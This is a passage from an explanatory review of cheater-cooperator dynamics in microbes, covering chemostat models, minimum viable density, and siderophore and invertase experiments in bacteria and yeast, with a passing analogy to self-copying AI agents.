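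At first the cheaters replace the cooperators. But the enzyme also washes out, and soon there are too few cooperators to replenish it. In Schuster and colleagues' example, where the incoming nutrient has a concentration of 1, cheaters need a digested-nutrient concentration of 0.0125 to hold their numbers and cooperators need 0.0167. Any level that sustains the cooperators therefore lets the cheaters increase. The cheaters then draw the digested nutrient down below what the cooperators need, and starve once the cooperators are gone.

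Schuster and colleagues prove that both variants die out from any starting mixture that includes cheaters, however few. This holds even if the flow rate and the nutrient supply fluctuate within fixed positive limits. Changes in density could rescue cooperators in Liu and colleagues' model because cooperators grew faster than cheaters in a sparse population, but in the chemostat model they grow more slowly at every density.

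The assumption that cooperators have no preferential access to what they make rules out coexistence here. In the notation used earlier, the private share *e* is zero, so a rare cooperator among cheaters gets only an equal share of its own contribution, which is negligible in a vessel of many millions of cells. Cheaters therefore take over, and the population then dies because the good is essential. With an outside supply of digested nutrient, cheaters could take over and survive.

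In *Strong cooperation or tragedy of the commons in the chemostat*, De Leenheer, Schuster and Smith (2018) show that cooperators can save themselves by becoming better at taking up the nutrient, if this lets them hold their numbers at a lower nutrient concentration than cheaters need. In one example, the cooperators need a concentration of about 0.0066 and the cheaters still need 0.0125. Cooperators that start at a density of 0.34 against 0.10 cheaters then drive the cheaters out. But if they start with less enzyme and at a density of 0.10 against 0.55 cheaters, both types die out, because too little enzyme is made before the population washes out. Turning each unit of nutrient into more cells doesn't help, since it doesn't change the concentration that cooperators need.

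In this model, both variants live on a single shared nutrient, so they still can't coexist indefinitely unless their populations hold steady at exactly the same nutrient concentration.

A population can also collapse before cheaters reach fixation. In *Putting theory to the test*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster model bacteria that make the enzyme only when they are dense. As the population thins, cooperators stop making the enzyme, so the cheaters' advantage fades and their share levels off. The population still collapses, because by then hardly any cells are making the enzyme. When Lynn and colleagues grew such bacteria with cheaters in a chemostat, the density fell below the detection limit in three of four cultures.

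### The smallest population that can survive

Cooperators can also die out without any cheaters. If growth depends on a shared good, a sparse population may make too little of it to replace the cells it loses. It then becomes sparser and makes even less. The density below which this happens is called the minimum viable density.

Schuster and colleagues' equations show how the minimum depends on conditions. With the values in their example, a population of cooperators alone settles at a density of 0.58, and the tipping point between survival and extinction lies near 0.005. Doubling the flow rate lowers the settled density to 0.31 and raises the tipping point to about 0.05. At two and a half times the original flow, the population dies out from any starting density. (The exact minimum also depends on how much enzyme and nutrient the vessel already holds.)

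In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) combine a minimum density with preferential access to the good. Their model describes yeast that digest sucrose outside the cell and keep a little of the resulting sugar. Below a threshold density of cooperators, all cells grow slowly, but cooperators grow faster than cheaters because of the sugar they keep. Above it, all cells have plenty of sugar, and cheaters grow faster.

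If the population starts with enough cells and enough cooperators, it spirals toward a stable mixture of cooperators and cheaters. Allen and Nowak (2013), in *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, explain the spiral as a feedback loop in which cheaters spread, sugar runs short, the population shrinks, cooperators regain the advantage, and the sugar supply recovers. If the population starts too small, it dies out even though the cooperators' share rises throughout the decline, so a rising share does not prove that a population is recovering.

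Cheaters can bring a population much closer to the minimum it needs to survive while hardly changing its size. Food is the main limit on total size, and a few cooperators may digest enough sugar for the whole population to use up that food. But after a large dilution, survival depends on how many cooperators remain.

Suppose a full culture of cooperators has 10,000 cells per microlitre and needs at least 5 cooperators per microlitre after dilution to recover. It can survive a 2,000-fold dilution. If cheaters spread until only a tenth of the cells are cooperators, and the total falls by 5% to 9,500, the culture has 950 cooperators per microlitre and can survive only a 190-fold dilution. Someone who counted only the total would see almost no difference. The same could be true of self-copying AI agents if they also needed a minimum number of contributors.

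This simple count probably overestimates the loss, because surviving cooperators outgrow cheaters while the population is sparse. In Sanchez and Gore's yeast, cheaters reduced total population size by less than 10% but cut the largest dilution the population could survive to about a fifth.

The speed of an environmental change can also affect whether a population survives. In Sanchez and Gore's model, a permanent increase in the daily dilution moves both the stable mixture and the boundary between survival and extinction. A sudden increase can leave a mixed population that was safe under the old conditions on the extinction side of the new boundary. If the same increase comes in smaller steps, the population has time to settle at a new mixture after each one and can survive a total increase that would have killed it if made all at once.

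## Laboratory experiments with bacteria

Many of the best-known experiments on cheating in bacteria use pyoverdine, the siderophore that *Pseudomonas* releases to gather iron. Kümmerli describes it as fluorescing yellow-green, which makes it easy to work with because producer colonies look green on a plate and non-producer colonies look white.

In a competition assay, the experimenter mixes the two types in a known ratio in a medium where apotransferrin, a human protein that binds iron, keeps free iron scarce. After a day or two, the experimenter spreads diluted samples on plates, counts the green and white colonies, and compares the counts with those at the start. Repeating the assay at several starting ratios shows whether a cheater's relative fitness depends on its share of the population.

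Some researchers calculate relative fitness by dividing one growth factor by the other, while others divide the numbers of doublings. If non-producers increase 8-fold and producers 4-fold, the first method gives 8/4 = 2 and the second gives 3/2 = 1.5. With either method, a value of 1 means that both grow equally fast.

In 2004 Griffin, West and Buckling used *P. aeruginosa* to study how the grouping of cells affects cheaters. They divided each of sixteen populations among twelve tubes, and started every population with equal numbers of producers and non-producers. In half the populations a single clone founded each tube, so cheaters had no producers to exploit. In the other half, two clones founded each tube. After each day's growth, they picked founders for the next set of tubes. For some populations they pooled all twelve tubes, so that tubes with more cells supplied more founders. For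 the others they took equal numbers from every tube.

Producers did better when one clone founded each tube and when the researchers pooled the tubes. These two factors and their interaction explained 94% of the variation in the producers' share. That share rose in one of the four treatments, fell in two, and didn't change significantly in the other. So how cells are grouped can determine which variant spreads. But every population started with equal shares of producers and cheaters, so the experiment couldn't show whether the cheaters' advantage changes as they become more common.

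### Does the advantage shrink or disappear?

A common summary of the later work is that cheaters invade when rare and stall when common. This requires a cheater's relative fitness to be above 1 when cheaters are rare and to fall to 1 at some higher share. An experiment can find that cheaters do better when they are rarer without showing that their relative fitness is ever above 1 or that it falls to 1.

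Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007), in *Frequency Dependence and Cooperation*, asked why cheaters' relative fitness should fall as they become more common. W. D. Hamilton, who developed the theory of cooperation among relatives in the 1960s, had found that the advantage of cooperating didn't depend on how common cooperators were. Ross-Gillespie and colleagues found two ways microbes could depart from this result, provided that cheating has a large effect on growth.

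Incomplete mixing can let cheaters and cooperators coexist because it gives cooperators more of the shared good than cheaters get. Suppose that making siderophores halves a cell's growth, and that growth is otherwise proportional to the amount of siderophore around the cell. If assortment, *r*, is 0.2, a cheater's relative fitness is 1.57 when cooperators are 90% of the population, 1 when they are 25%, and 0.57 when they are 10%. The population therefore settles at 25% cooperators. With complete mixing, a cheater's relative fitness is 2 whatever the percentage of cooperators, and cheaters take over.

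The other mechanism works in a fully mixed flask. If cooperators grow at a rate of 1 and cheaters at a rate of 1 + *b*, and growth stops after a time *T*, the cheater's relative fitness is exp(*bT*). When a flask has many cheaters, it has little siderophore and growth stops sooner, so *T* is smaller and the cheaters have less time to pull ahead. Their advantage shrinks, but they keep some of it as long as the bacteria grow at all.

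In a more realistic version of this model, cheaters grow twice as fast as cooperators and put twice as much strain on the food. If the flask starts at 1% of the density that cooperators alone could reach, the cheaters' relative fitness is about 50 when they start at 1% of the population, 10 when they start at half, and 7 when they start at 99%. Their relative fitness falls steeply as their starting share rises, but they would still take over if someone kept diluting the culture.

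Ross-Gillespie and colleagues then tested the growth-based explanation. They used three pairs of *P. aeruginosa* strains, so that a quirk of one mutant couldn't cause the result. Ultraviolet light had created one of the non-producers, and researchers had made another by deleting a single gene. The third arose spontaneously in an iron-poor culture and was found alongside its producing relatives after 19 daily transfers. The team grew the mixtures in shaken liquid to keep assortment low.

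Both the cheaters' relative fitness and the total growth of the mixture fell as the starting share of cheaters rose. Shortening the growth period weakened the effect on fitness, as the model predicts. The experiment therefore supports a mechanism that shrinks the cheaters' advantage as they become more common but cannot by itself produce a stable mixture. A decline in the cheaters' relative fitness is evidence of coexistence only if it goes from above 1 to below 1.

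Cheaters also stayed ahead in two studies that varied the food supply. In *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria*, cooperators did better relative to cheaters in richer media but were never fitter than them. *Resource heterogeneity and the evolution of public goods cooperation* reports the same pattern over 48 hours in media with low, intermediate and high resources. The cooperators' fitness relative to cheaters averaged 0.88 across the poorest and richest media. Both results suggest that cheaters would take over, though two days of growth is too short to show whether they do.

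### Crowding and the cost of the molecule

In *Density Dependence and Cooperation*, Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2009) concluded from theory that higher densities are relatively unfavourable for cooperation when the product is a public good. This fits the idea that cheaters are closer to producers when density is high.

In the 2007 model of a fully mixed flask, by contrast, starting at 10% of the maximum density instead of 1% cuts the relative fitness of rare cheaters from about 50 to about 9, because the population grows less before reaching the maximum. The two results are compatible, since one concerns the distance between cells and the other how long they compete. But putting more cells into a flask changes both, so the outcome may depend on whether the flask is shaken.

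Whether making pyoverdine slows growth also depends on which nutrient is scarce. In *Nutrient limitation determines the fitness of cheaters in bacterial siderophore cooperation*, Sexton and Schuster (2017) used a model of the cell's metabolism to calculate that it does so only when carbon or nitrogen, which the cell uses to make pyoverdine, limits growth. They then grew producers and non-producers together in continuous culture. Non-producers had a large advantage and spread to a high share of the population when carbon limited growth, but not when phosphorus did.

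In the notation of the theory, the cost *c* was close to zero when phosphorus ran short. The same two strains can therefore produce opposite outcomes in media that differ in one nutrient, so their genes alone are not enough to predict the equilibrium.

### Cheaters inside a caterpillar

A living host is less uniform than a flask. Harrison, Browning and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperation and virulence in acute Pseudomonas aeruginosa infections*, injected waxmoth larvae with producers, non-producers or an even mixture. Each larva received about a hundred bacteria, and each group had thirty larvae. Producers killed the larvae in 12 hours on average, two hours sooner than non-producers. Mixed infections took an intermediate time to kill.

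Separate measurements of growth over eight hours suggested that the non-producers were living partly off the producers. Non-producers grew faster in mixed infections than alone, while producers grew more slowly. This strain met two of the three criteria that Leeks and colleagues set out, since it did worse alone and harmed its partner. It did not meet the third, because it multiplied slightly less than the producers in the same larva.

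Harrison and colleagues then varied the starting share of non-producers from 3% to 90%, with ten larvae per group and 18 hours of growth. The relative fitness of non-producers rose as they became rarer, but only to about the level of producers, with no significant difference at shares of 10% and below. With so few larvae, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but it offers no clear evidence that rare cheaters invade.

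The same cheater did noticeably better in test tubes than in caterpillars. The researchers suggest two likely reasons. Bacteria probably mix less inside a caterpillar, so producers have more producers as neighbours. They also reach only about 10 million cells per millilitre there, compared with about 100 million in a tube, so a cheater is less likely to be near a producer.

### One siderophore that cheaters can use and one that they can't

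Almost all of this evidence comes from studies of pyoverdine. Sathe, Mathew and colleagues repeated the main experiments with *Burkholderia cenocepacia*, a bacterium that makes two other siderophores, ornibactin and pyochelin (*Genetic architecture constrains exploitation of siderophore cooperation in the bacterium Burkholderia cenocepacia*, 2019). They built strains that made both siderophores, only one, or neither, and gave the non-producer a red fluorescent protein so that a machine could count its cells. They then varied the starting share of non-producers from 1% to 99%, as well as the density, the length of the competition and whether the culture was shaken.

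The non-producer outcompeted the strain that made only pyochelin but lost to the strain that made only ornibactin under all conditions. These differences disappeared when iron was plentiful.

The order of the genes explains this result. Cells transcribe the gene for the ornibactin receptor together with the genes for making ornibactin, and the receptor gene comes later in the sequence. Deleting one of the synthesis genes also reduced the messenger RNA from the receptor gene, but not from a synthesis gene that came before the deleted one. The mutant saved resources by not making ornibactin, but it was short of the receptors it needed to take ornibactin up.

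Sathe and colleagues confirmed this by giving the non-producer an extra copy of the receptor gene on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. The non-producer then also outcompeted the ornibactin producer, even though the plasmid slightly slowed its growth. In *Pseudomonas*, the cell controls the pyoverdine receptor separately, so a mutant can stop making pyoverdine and still take it up.

To explain why this protective linkage isn't more common among siderophores, Sathe and colleagues suggest that controlling production and receptors separately has its own benefit. A cell that arrives where others have already released plenty of siderophore can make more receptors without making more siderophore. The protection from linkage is also incomplete. A mutation that reduces production without stopping it may reduce the number of receptors too, and whether such a mutant spreads depends on which reduction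 matters more.

Non-producers could exploit pyochelin, but the effect of frequency was the reverse of that in *P. aeruginosa*. They did better as they became more common. They lost to the pyochelin producer when they started below 10% but won when they were common, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. Accelerating returns would produce this pattern, but the competition results alone can't show that they caused it.

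### Are non-producers really cheaters?

In 2013 Zhang and Rainey argued that biologists had been too quick to treat pyoverdine as a public good and non-producers as cheaters. They tested non-producers of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that had evolved in the laboratory in the same environment where they arose. Pyoverdine wasn't required there, so the mutants could gain an advantage simply by not making it. In other conditions the outcome ranged from social to asocial, and Zhang and Rainey questioned whether pyoverdine is generally a social trait. Kümmerli and Ross-Gillespie defended the social explanation in 2014, arguing that the variation between conditions was compatible with social evolution theory.

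The two sides disagree partly about what counts as the normal case. Several of the experiments above support the point about conditions. *Burkholderia* non-producers had no advantage in iron-rich medium, and *P. aeruginosa* non-producers didn't spread when phosphorus was limiting.

But when iron is scarce, non-producing *P. fluorescens*, the species that Zhang and Rainey studied, can pass the full test. In *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats*, Morgan, Quigley and colleagues (2012) grew the bacteria in unshaken tubes with apotransferrin for 48 hours, or about six generations. Earlier work had shown that the non-producer grew much worse than the producer when each was alone in such a medium. In mixtures, the non-producer grew better than it did alone and increased its share, whether it started at 50% or 0.01%. The producers grew less than they did alone when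 the non-producer started at 50%. When it started at 0.01%, the researchers detected no harm to the producers, as expected with one cheater for every 10,000 cells.

Zhang and Rainey seem right to warn against calling a strain a cheater just because it doesn't make a molecule. Their objection doesn't invalidate the assays that compared growth alone with growth in a mixture under iron starvation.

### When other mutations matter more

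Morgan and colleagues' main experiment ran for longer and started with mixtures in which cheaters made up 0.01% to 50%. The team moved 1% of each culture to fresh medium every 48 hours and stopped after six transfers, or about 40 generations. Without viruses present, cheaters that started at 0.1% or less declined, while those that started at higher shares tended to increase.

The bacteria had not lived in this medium before, so some mutations could greatly improve their growth in it, probably by more than they would gain by not making siderophores. Such a mutation is more likely to arise in the variant with more cells. Each tube started with about 10 million cells, and at the lowest starting share of cheaters, only about 1,000 of them were cheaters. When a cooperator gains the mutation, its descendants spread and carry the gene for cooperation with them.

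The researchers' model shows how one-sided this race is. In a population of 500,000 cells, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of gaining a useful mutation, five such mutations arise on average. If 0.1% of the cells are cheaters, the chance that only cooperators gain a useful mutation is about 99%, and the chance that only cheaters do is about 3 in 100,000. If 10% are cheaters, the chance that only cooperators gain one falls to about 60%, and in most of the remaining cases both variants do. In very large populations both almost always gain one, and in very small populations neither does, so the effect is largest at intermediate sizes.

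Morgan and colleagues also infected half the cultures with a bacterial virus, which forced the bacteria to keep evolving resistance. Cheaters did worse overall in the cultures with the virus. The researchers had expected the virus to harm rare cheaters most, but its effect didn't depend on the cheaters' starting share, perhaps because the need to adapt to the new medium was a more important pressure.

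This check on cheaters favors whichever variant is already common, so it would also stop a few cooperators from invading a population of cheaters. It works only while the population can still adapt further to its environment. In a well-adapted population, rare cheaters would probably increase, as they did from 0.01% in the short-term result.

No single summary fits all of these experiments. The table shows the direction of change at each end of the range and what would happen if that change continued.

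| Experiment | Rare cheaters | Common cheaters | Outcome if this continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P. aeruginosa*, shaken flasks (Ross-Gillespie and colleagues) | Higher relative fitness | Lower relative fitness | Takeover unless relative fitness falls to 1 |
| *P. aeruginosa*, waxmoth larvae (Harrison and colleagues) | About equal at 10% or less | Lose | No clear invasion |
| *B. cenocepacia*, pyochelin only (Sathe and colleagues) | Lose below 10% | Win | Starting mix decides |
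| *B. cenocepacia*, ornibactin only (Sathe and colleagues) | Lose | Lose | Cheaters die out |
| *P. fluorescens*, 48 hours (Morgan and colleagues) | Win at 0.01% | Win at 50% | Takeover, if cheaters also win above 50% |
| *P. fluorescens*, 40 generations (Morgan and colleagues) | Lose at 0.1% or less | Win at 50% | Starting mix decides |

None of these results establishes that a mixture of cheaters and cooperators is stable. That would require an experiment in which the cheaters' share converged on the same value from both lower and higher starting points, or at least one in which cheaters and cooperators each increased when rare. The *P. fluorescens* work did not test whether rare cooperators increase, because every mixture started with at least 50% cooperators.

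### How cooperators adapt to cheaters

Cooperators can evolve as well. O'Brien, Luján and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation to public goods cheats in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, kept six populations of producers in tubes where 90% of the cells were cheaters, and six without cheaters. Each population consisted of six tubes, each started from a single producer colony. After each period of growth, the researchers pooled the tubes and spread the cells on plates with an antibiotic that only the producers could survive. They picked new founders at random from the survivors and added fresh cheaters. The producers could therefore evolve in response to the cheaters, but the cheaters could not evolve in return.

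After 18 rounds, or about 190 generations, the researchers competed the evolved producers against their ancestor. Producers that had evolved with cheaters did better than those that had not, but only when cheaters were present. The two groups grew equally well alone, so the adaptation had no obvious drawback. Both groups had generally become less fit than the ancestor, perhaps because founding each tube from one colony let harmful mutations accumulate. When cheaters were present, the adaptation was just enough to make up for this loss.

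The producers that evolved with cheaters had adapted partly by making less siderophore than both their ancestor and the populations without cheaters. In five of the six populations a new type of colony appeared, and in three it replaced all the others. Its cells made less of the siderophore pyoverdine and more pyocyanin, a toxin that can also make iron soluble. Adding pyocyanin to iron-poor cultures helped both siderophore producers and non-producers grow, but it helped the non-producers more.

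Pyocyanin may thus be a public good too, and the producers may have switched to it from one that takes more resources to make. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cheaters on pyocyanin would gain little because making it takes so few resources, though they don't rule out that such cheaters could evolve. The experiment doesn't show where the mixture would have settled, because the researchers reset the cheaters to 90% every round.

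### Cheating on shared enzymes

The new colonies that O'Brien and colleagues sequenced had all lost a stretch of DNA that included *lasR*, a gene for quorum sensing. In quorum sensing, cells release a signal molecule and switch on certain genes when the signal builds up, which usually means that many cells are nearby. The protein made from *lasR* responds to the signal by switching on genes, including those for enzymes that the cell releases to digest protein.

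A cell without a working *lasR* makes little of these enzymes but can still feed on what its neighbours digest. In 2007 Sandoz, Mitzimberg and Schuster grew *P. aeruginosa* in conditions where it needed quorum sensing to grow. Mutants with a defective *lasR* appeared after about 100 generations. When the researchers mixed an engineered *lasR* mutant with its parent strain, the mutant had a growth advantage.

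How far such mutants can spread depends on the food. Sathe and colleagues describe work by Dandekar and colleagues, who found that these mutants could free-ride on other cells' protein-digesting enzymes but grew poorly in certain media. Quorum sensing also controls enzymes that the cell needs to break down other nutrients, so a mutant that stops sharing also becomes worse at using those nutrients. This resembles the ornibactin case, except that here the link is between two different traits. Some biologists doubt that such links evolved to stop cheaters. The links may exist simply because controlling several traits with one signal is efficient.

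In Lynn and colleagues' model, the population collapses even though the share of quorum-sensing cheaters levels off, so a steady share doesn't necessarily mean that a population is safe. A missing *lasR* isn't enough to identify a cheater, because in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment the mutation spread among producers that were under pressure from cheaters.

### Cheaters that destroy their own population

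*Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium that forms spores when it starves, provides some of the clearest evidence that cheaters can drive a population extinct. In 2003 Fiegna and Velicer mixed cheaters with normal cells and put the mixtures through several cycles of starvation, spore formation and regrowth.

The outcome differed between cheater strains, even though they belonged to the same species and cheated on the same process. Some persisted at a high share with little effect on the total population, while others persisted after a severe crash. In some mixtures the cheaters died out and the normal cells survived, and in others the whole population died. Coexistence over several cycles does not prove that the two types had reached an equilibrium.

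In an experiment cited by O'Brien and colleagues, *M. xanthus* cooperators also evolved ways of suppressing cheaters, though how they did it is unclear.

A crash can also help cooperators recover if the survivors divide into small groups. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, engineered *Escherichia coli* so that a shared signal molecule switched on resistance to gentamicin, an antibiotic that kills bacteria. Producers made the signal, and cheaters only responded to it. They spread each population over many small wells, let the signal build up for about 15 hours and then added the antibiotic.

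Populations with more cheaters built up less signal and lost more cells. Populations with 20% producers crashed more deeply at stronger doses. The share of producers hardly changed in this first round because every well had started with about the same mixture.

The second round started from the few survivors, so the share of producers now varied widely between wells by chance. If 20% of the cells are producers, a well founded by one cell has a 1 in 5 chance of containing only producers. With three founders the chance is 1 in 125, and with ten it is about 1 in 10 million. Wells with only producers tolerated the antibiotic best and grew back most, so both the total number of cells and the producers' share rose across the pooled wells.

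The researchers followed complete sets of wells through the second round in only a few cases. For the rest, they measured wells of pure producers and pure cheaters separately and calculated the combined result. Mutants that could resist the antibiotic without the signal appeared more often at lower doses or with more cells at the start, and these mutants could also rescue the cheaters.

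## Laboratory experiments with yeast that share digested sugar

Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, grows best on simple sugars such as glucose and fructose. Sucrose, or table sugar, is a glucose molecule joined to a fructose molecule, and yeast cells import it slowly or not at all. Most strains make invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose in the gap between the cell membrane and the outer wall. About 99% of the resulting sugar drifts away to other cells.

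Yeast needs a single gene, *SUC2*, to make invertase, an enzyme that digests sugar. A cell without that gene uses no resources to make the enzyme but can still live on sugar that its neighbours have digested. Researchers can therefore create a cheater by deleting that gene, and they have tested such cheaters both when rare and when common.

### Each strain can invade the other

Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, mixed a cooperator strain that had a working *SUC2* gene with a cheater strain that lacked it. The strains carried fluorescent proteins of different colours so that a machine could count each one. The researchers grew them together in well-mixed sucrose medium and diluted the cultures to the same starting density every day.

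Rare cheaters increased among cooperators. Over a wide range of conditions, rare cooperators also increased among cheaters, and the two strains settled into a stable mixture. The bacterial experiments lacked this evidence, which also rules out a simple prisoner's dilemma.

Gore and colleagues then changed the outcome in two ways. First, they reduced the histidine in the medium. Cells need this amino acid to grow, and the cheater could make it but the cooperator couldn't. The reduction therefore slowed only the cooperators, which had the same effect as increasing the growth disadvantage of cooperating, and their share of the mixture fell.

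The second way was to add glucose, which gave all cells some sugar without help from cooperators. With enough glucose, the cooperators disappeared.

Cells also make more invertase when a little glucose is present and less when there is plenty. A cooperator surrounded by other cooperators therefore makes less enzyme than one surrounded by cheaters. Gore and colleagues call this facultative cheating. Because of it, the cost of cooperation, *c*, varies, although the simplest model treats it as constant.

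### What the measured values predict

Gore and colleagues estimated that a cooperator keeps about 1% of the sugar it digests, and that growth rate is roughly proportional to the sugar supply raised to the power 0.15. These estimates correspond to *e* = 0.01 and *a* = 0.15 in the payoff model with diminishing returns. The curve is much flatter than the square root used in the earlier examples. A cell with a tenth of the full sugar supply grows at 71% of the full rate, and one with a hundredth grows at 50%.

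A lone cooperator among cheaters thus grows at half the full rate on the 1% that it keeps, before subtracting *c*, the growth lost to making the enzyme, so it can invade if *c* is below about 0.50. When everyone cooperates, the same 1% raises growth by only 0.0015, so cooperators can exclude cheaters only if *c* is below that. The two strains coexist at any value of *c* between these limits, the upper of which is more than 300 times the lower.

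This wide range explains why coexistence was easy to find. It doesn't mean that cooperators are common. Their share at equilibrium is the value of *f* that satisfies

(0.01 + 0.99*f*)^0.15 − (0.99*f*)^0.15 = *c*.

The solution is about 10% cooperators for *c* = 0.01 and about 1% for *c* = 0.05. (These shares are arithmetic on the model and not measurements.)

A prediction this sensitive needs an accurate measurement of how much making invertase slows growth. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, measured this with a different pair of strains. They grew producers and non-producers together for a day on scarce glucose without sucrose. Scarce glucose triggers invertase production, but the enzyme is useless without sucrose, so the producers made it without benefiting. The non-producers went through 4%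 more doublings than the producers, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

If that 4% means a cost of about 0.04, the model predicts slightly under 2% cooperators, but costs within two standard errors of the measurement give shares from less than 1% to 8%. In a later experiment with the strains Gore and colleagues used, cooperators settled at 8.6%, which would require a cost of about 0.012 in the model. The model therefore correctly predicts coexistence and can be fitted to the observed share of cooperators, but the measured cost is too uncertain to predict that share in advance.

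The model also shows why extra glucose and scarce histidine should reinforce each other. With *c* = 0.01, cooperators disappear once the outside supply of glucose reaches about a tenth of the sugar that a full population of cooperators would digest. With *c* = 0.05, they disappear at a little over a hundredth.

The outside supply can also be a nutrient other than sugar. In *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013) used a richer sucrose medium in which non-producers could grow by themselves, probably on amino acids. Rare cooperators lost their advantage, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers chose this medium to test whether expansion into new territory could favour cooperators even in the harsher game, and they found that it could.

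### Was coexistence ever surprising?

In *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) argue that coexistence in yeast seemed puzzling only because biologists started from the standard use of the replicator equation, which wrongly assumes that all variants would grow equally fast if they didn't interact. Yeast in sucrose breaks this assumption because a rare producer can live on the sugar it keeps, while a rare non-producer can't.

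They illustrate the difference with equations for the numbers of cooperators, *n*₁, and cheaters, *n*₂:

d*n*₁/d*t* = *n*₁(*r*₁ − 3*n*₁ − 5*n*₂)

d*n*₂/d*t* = *n*₂(*r*₂ + *n*₁ − 4*n*₂).

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the growth rates that each type would have without interactions. The other numbers are how much each type helps or hinders itself and the other, and on their own they make a prisoner's dilemma. If *r*₂ is 1, cheaters alone settle at a density of 0.25, where a rare cooperator grows at the rate *r*₁ − 1.25. The cooperator dies out if *r*₁ is also 1 but invades if *r*₁ is 2, and the population then settles at 37.5% cooperators even though the interactions haven't changed.

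This criticism applies more to the labels than to Gore and colleagues' model, which already gives a rare producer its advantage by including the share of sugar that a producer keeps for itself. Tarnita and Traulsen have a stronger objection to tracking the proportions of the two types without their absolute numbers. If the types differ in their basic growth rates and the population has a limited size, no equation for the proportions alone can describe what happens. Gore and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by starting each day at the same density.

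### Full cultures with few cooperators

Sanchez and Gore let the density vary. They grew the yeast in wells of 200 microlitres and diluted every culture 667-fold each day, regardless of how many cells it contained. A culture that had grown poorly therefore started the next day with fewer cells.

When the researchers plotted cell numbers and the cooperators' share separately for four cultures, the changes looked erratic, but plotting one against the other revealed spirals. They then followed 60 cultures that started at different densities and cooperator shares for five days, or about 50 generations, and another 60 that started near the expected equilibrium for eight days. Cultures with enough cells spiralled towards a mixture with 8.6% cooperators. Cultures that started too sparse died out while the cooperators' share was rising, as the model had predicted, though measurements at such low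 densities were noisy.

At equilibrium the mixed cultures had 57,800 cells per microlitre, only 3% fewer than the 59,600 in cultures of cooperators alone. But the mixed cultures contained about 5,000 cooperators per microlitre, roughly a twelfth as many as the pure cultures.

To find out whether this mattered, Sanchez and Gore diluted six cultures of each kind 32,000-fold on one day and then went back to the usual 667-fold. All six pure cultures recovered and all six mixed cultures died. A pure well would have restarted with about 370 cooperators. A mixed one would have restarted with about 30, along with more than 300 cheaters. (These numbers follow from the densities and the volume of the wells.)

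Sanchez and Gore repeated the test at ten dilution strengths and found the fivefold loss of tolerance mentioned earlier. This loss is smaller than one would expect from the twelvefold drop in cooperators.

The cultures also behaved as the model predicted under sudden and stepwise changes. When Sanchez and Gore permanently raised the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one step, only one of six mixed cultures survived. When they first raised it to 1,333-fold and waited ten days before the second increase, all six mixed cultures in that group survived. All the pure cultures survived both treatments. Six cultures per group give only rough survival rates, but chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two mixed groups in less than 2% of such experiments.

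Both tests used dilution, which removes cooperators and cheaters in equal proportion, as deleting copies of an AI agent at random would. Sanchez and Gore expect similar results from temporary changes in temperature, sugar or acidity, but didn't test these. A change that hurt cooperators more than cheaters, as scarce histidine does, could be worse.

### Mixtures that outgrow pure cooperators

Cheaters hardly reduced the number of cells in Sanchez and Gore's cultures, but in MacLean and colleagues' experiments their presence could increase it. MacLean and colleagues put producers and non-producers on agar plates with 2% sucrose, in proportions from no producers to all producers, and counted the cells after they had used up the sugar. Plates with both types had more cells than plates with only one.

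The simplest snowdrift game suggests how this can happen. Two players each receive *b* if at least one of them contributes. A lone contributor pays *c*, and two contributors pay *c*/2 each. If players meet at random, the average payoff is

(2*b* − *c*)(*f* − *f*²/2).

This is highest when everyone contributes, but the curve is nearly flat there, so a population with 10% cheaters falls only 1% below the maximum. If contributors also waste a little when they are very common, the best mixture will include some cheaters.

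Using a detailed model of yeast metabolism, MacLean and colleagues found that yeast grows fast when glucose is abundant but makes fewer new cells from each unit of sugar. A population of only producers digests sucrose quickly, which makes glucose abundant. Replacing some producers with non-producers slows digestion, so the population makes more cells from the same amount of sugar.

The other waste is that cells keep making invertase after the sucrose is gone, because they adjust production to the glucose around them and not to the remaining sucrose. In the model, removing either kind of waste made the pure producer population the most productive again. So did perfect mixing, which gives every cell the same access to sugar.

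The researchers could test two of these conditions. The mixture lost its advantage at a very low sucrose concentration, where cells no longer waste abundant sugar, and also in vigorously shaken liquid. The researchers had no obvious way to make yeast respond to sucrose instead of glucose, so the evidence for the other kind of waste comes only from the model.

Selection doesn't necessarily lead to the most productive mixture. MacLean and colleagues competed the two strains on the plates at several starting ratios. They estimated that the strains would be equally fit at about 38% producers if the cells were well mixed when placed on the agar, and at about 46% if the strains started in separate patches. According to their model, these mixtures would produce more cells than producers alone but fewer than the best possible mixture.

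Both estimates are far above the 2% that Gore and colleagues' values predict for a cost of 0.04. Sugar spreads less evenly through agar than through shaken liquid, so producers probably keep more of it. The estimates come from curves fitted to single competitions, and the researchers didn't transfer the mixtures repeatedly to see whether they would settle at those shares.

MacLean and colleagues' non-producer also depends only partly on producers. It can import sucrose whole and split it inside the cell, so it grew alone on sucrose at 0.46 doublings an hour, compared with 0.56 for the producer. When producers are already very common, adding more of them reduces the total number of cells. MacLean and colleagues doubt that making invertase in such a population should still be called "cooperation".

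### What happens over a hundred generations

Engineered strains show clearly how two fixed strategies compete, but they represent few of the changes evolution could produce. Deleting *SUC2* removes invertase completely, while mutations in nature might reduce or increase production. Engineered strains may also differ in other traits, as Gore and colleagues' strains did in their need for histidine. An experiment of five or eight days can show two strains approaching an equilibrium, but it gives a rare useful mutation little time to arise and spread. Two studies from 2024 ran long enough for the cooperators to change.

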